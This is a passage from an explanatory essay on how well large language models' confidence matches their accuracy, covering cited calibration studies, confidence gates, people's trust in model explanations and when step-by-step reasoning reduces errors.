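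The gate on option probability lets through more answers but half as many errors. The figures are probably a little optimistic, because the thresholds were chosen and tested on the same questions. The best threshold for option probability also varied by model, from 91% for two to 100% after rounding for four, so a 90% gate wouldn't suit every model even without reasoning.

Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 100 questions from each of 20 medical specialties. The models gave an explanation and an answer, then a confidence score in response to a second prompt.

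| Model | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini's ECE is almost equal to its error rate of 9.6%, so its confidence was probably close to 100% on nearly every answer. The average ECE across six models was 0.041 for skin conditions and 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single confidence threshold for all of medicine could let through many more errors in some specialties than in others. With only 100 questions per specialty, chance also raises each ECE somewhat.

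Evidence from outside exams is more limited, but it also suggests that models can be confident when they are wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives*, models had to work out from written accounts where in the brain a patient's seizures began. Adding examples of an epilepsy specialist's reasoning to the prompt raised the models' confidence, measured by how concentrated their likelihood estimates were, by 21%, but confident answers could still be wrong. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, the correlation between models' self-rated certainty and their accuracy was never above 0.124, and models presented 88.4% of the worst errors with high confidence.

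### Models that don't act on their confidence

Instead of building a gate, a designer could tell the model to search or ask for help when it is unsure. This works only if the model's behaviour follows its confidence. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it does in seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In the first experiment, the models estimated the chances of future events and then placed bets at the odds on Metaculus, a forecasting site. A model that gives an event a 70% chance should bet on it if the market odds imply 50%. No model followed its own estimate more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models usually bet against theirs. Most of the models had no trouble with the same task for a coin toss, so arithmetic doesn't explain the failures. Seeing the market odds may have changed the models' estimates, but a model that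 moved its estimate only partway towards the market's should still have bet on the same side.

In the second experiment, models answered trivia questions with a search tool that always gave the right answer, which they were meant to use only when unsure. Pal and colleagues measured whether models searched less often as their confidence rose, on a scale where 1 is perfectly consistent and 0 is no relation. Most results were moderately positive, but some were close to zero. In the third experiment, they told the model its answer was wrong and recorded whether it changed the answer. The GPT models were the most likely to keep the answers they were confident in and change the others. Gemini 2.5 Pro did no better than much smaller open models.

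Better calibration hardly predicted more consistent behaviour. The average correlation with consistency was 0.17 for calibration and 0.51 for accuracy, though neither figure is precise with seven models.

Part of the gap may arise because the models gave some of their confidence readings in a single letter or word but reasoned by default when they replied to users. In the third experiment, telling the open models to answer without extended reasoning made their behaviour somewhat more consistent with their confidence. Asking them to state a confidence at the end of the first answer helped more. Stated confidence tracked the decision to abstain quite well in Kumaran's tests, but there the model saw its own answer again before deciding. If a system has to search whenever confidence is low, it seems safer to have a separate program read the confidence and start the search.

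### How people judge the answers

A wrong answer that gets past a system's checks reaches a person who may not notice the error. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested this with 301 participants in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025). The participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. Some questions came from MMLU, with answers by GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2, and others were trivia questions without answer options.

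On the MMLU questions, participants generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their estimates were also poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of about 0.60. The models' own option probabilities did better, with an AUROC of 0.75, but the explanations didn't convey that information to participants.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. Participants trusted long explanations more than short ones, and short ones more than a bare statement such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]." They were no better at spotting mistakes with the long explanations (AUROC 0.54) than with the bare statements (0.57). The model wrote these explanations in response to a second prompt, after it had picked its answer, so they weren't reasoning traces. A trace that showed real doubts might affect readers differently.

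Most participants weren't experts, and on the multiple-choice questions they gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. A gate that relied on checkers like these would be almost useless. In the example of 1,000 cases, they would probably catch far fewer than 42% of the errors, and reasoned answering would then leave fewer mistakes.

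Wording that matched the model's confidence helped people judge its answers. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the trials in which "I am not sure" accompanied a low probability and "I am sure" a high one, people's estimates were better calibrated and people were better at identifying mistakes. This approach requires an informative probability. If the probability came from the end of a reasoning trace, nearly every answer might begin with "I am sure".

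Asking a model afterwards how well it did may not help either. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbots with people on football predictions, sketch recognition and factual questions. People lowered their estimates after doing badly and the chatbots didn't, according to Bittel's Carnegie Mellon University article *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*. Gemini predicted that it would identify about 10 of 20 sketches, identified fewer than one on average, and then estimated that it had got 14.4 right.

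On at least one task, predicting football games, ChatGPT was better calibrated than the human participants. It predicted 66.4% of the games correctly and estimated its accuracy at 67.1%. The study used free versions of the chatbots from 2023 onwards. A model might give better estimates if the system told it which of its answers were wrong.

### When reasoning is still worth it

Overconfidence matters little in a system that acts on every answer and shows nobody its confidence. In the gate example, such a system makes 200 mistakes when the model answers directly and 150 when it reasons first, so reasoning is the better choice.

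Even when a gate sends low-confidence answers to checkers, reasoning gives better results if it raises accuracy enough. In Kumaran's tests, Qwen3 235B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 43% without thinking to 87% with it, so errors fell from 570 to 130 per 1,000 questions. Even if all 130 passed unchecked, a gate on the answers given without thinking would have to stop more than 440 of the 570 errors to do better, and it would probably send many correct answers to the checkers too.

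Small models may not get this benefit. In *The economics of accuracy for medical reasoning with large language models*, step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on a set of medical questions by 6.9 percentage points for Gemma-3 1B and by 3.9 for Gemma-3 4B. For models like these, reasoning could cause more errors and also make those errors less likely to be caught.

A system can also combine the results it gets with and without reasoning. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B check answers against their sources in both modes, then averaged the label probabilities. On questions about COVID-19, where reasoning happened to help, recall at the strict threshold was 26.6% without reasoning, 70.6% with it and 79.2% for the average. Across the sets, the average generally roughly matched or beat the better mode. Adding the direct answer takes very little extra computation, since the model has to produce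 only one more label.
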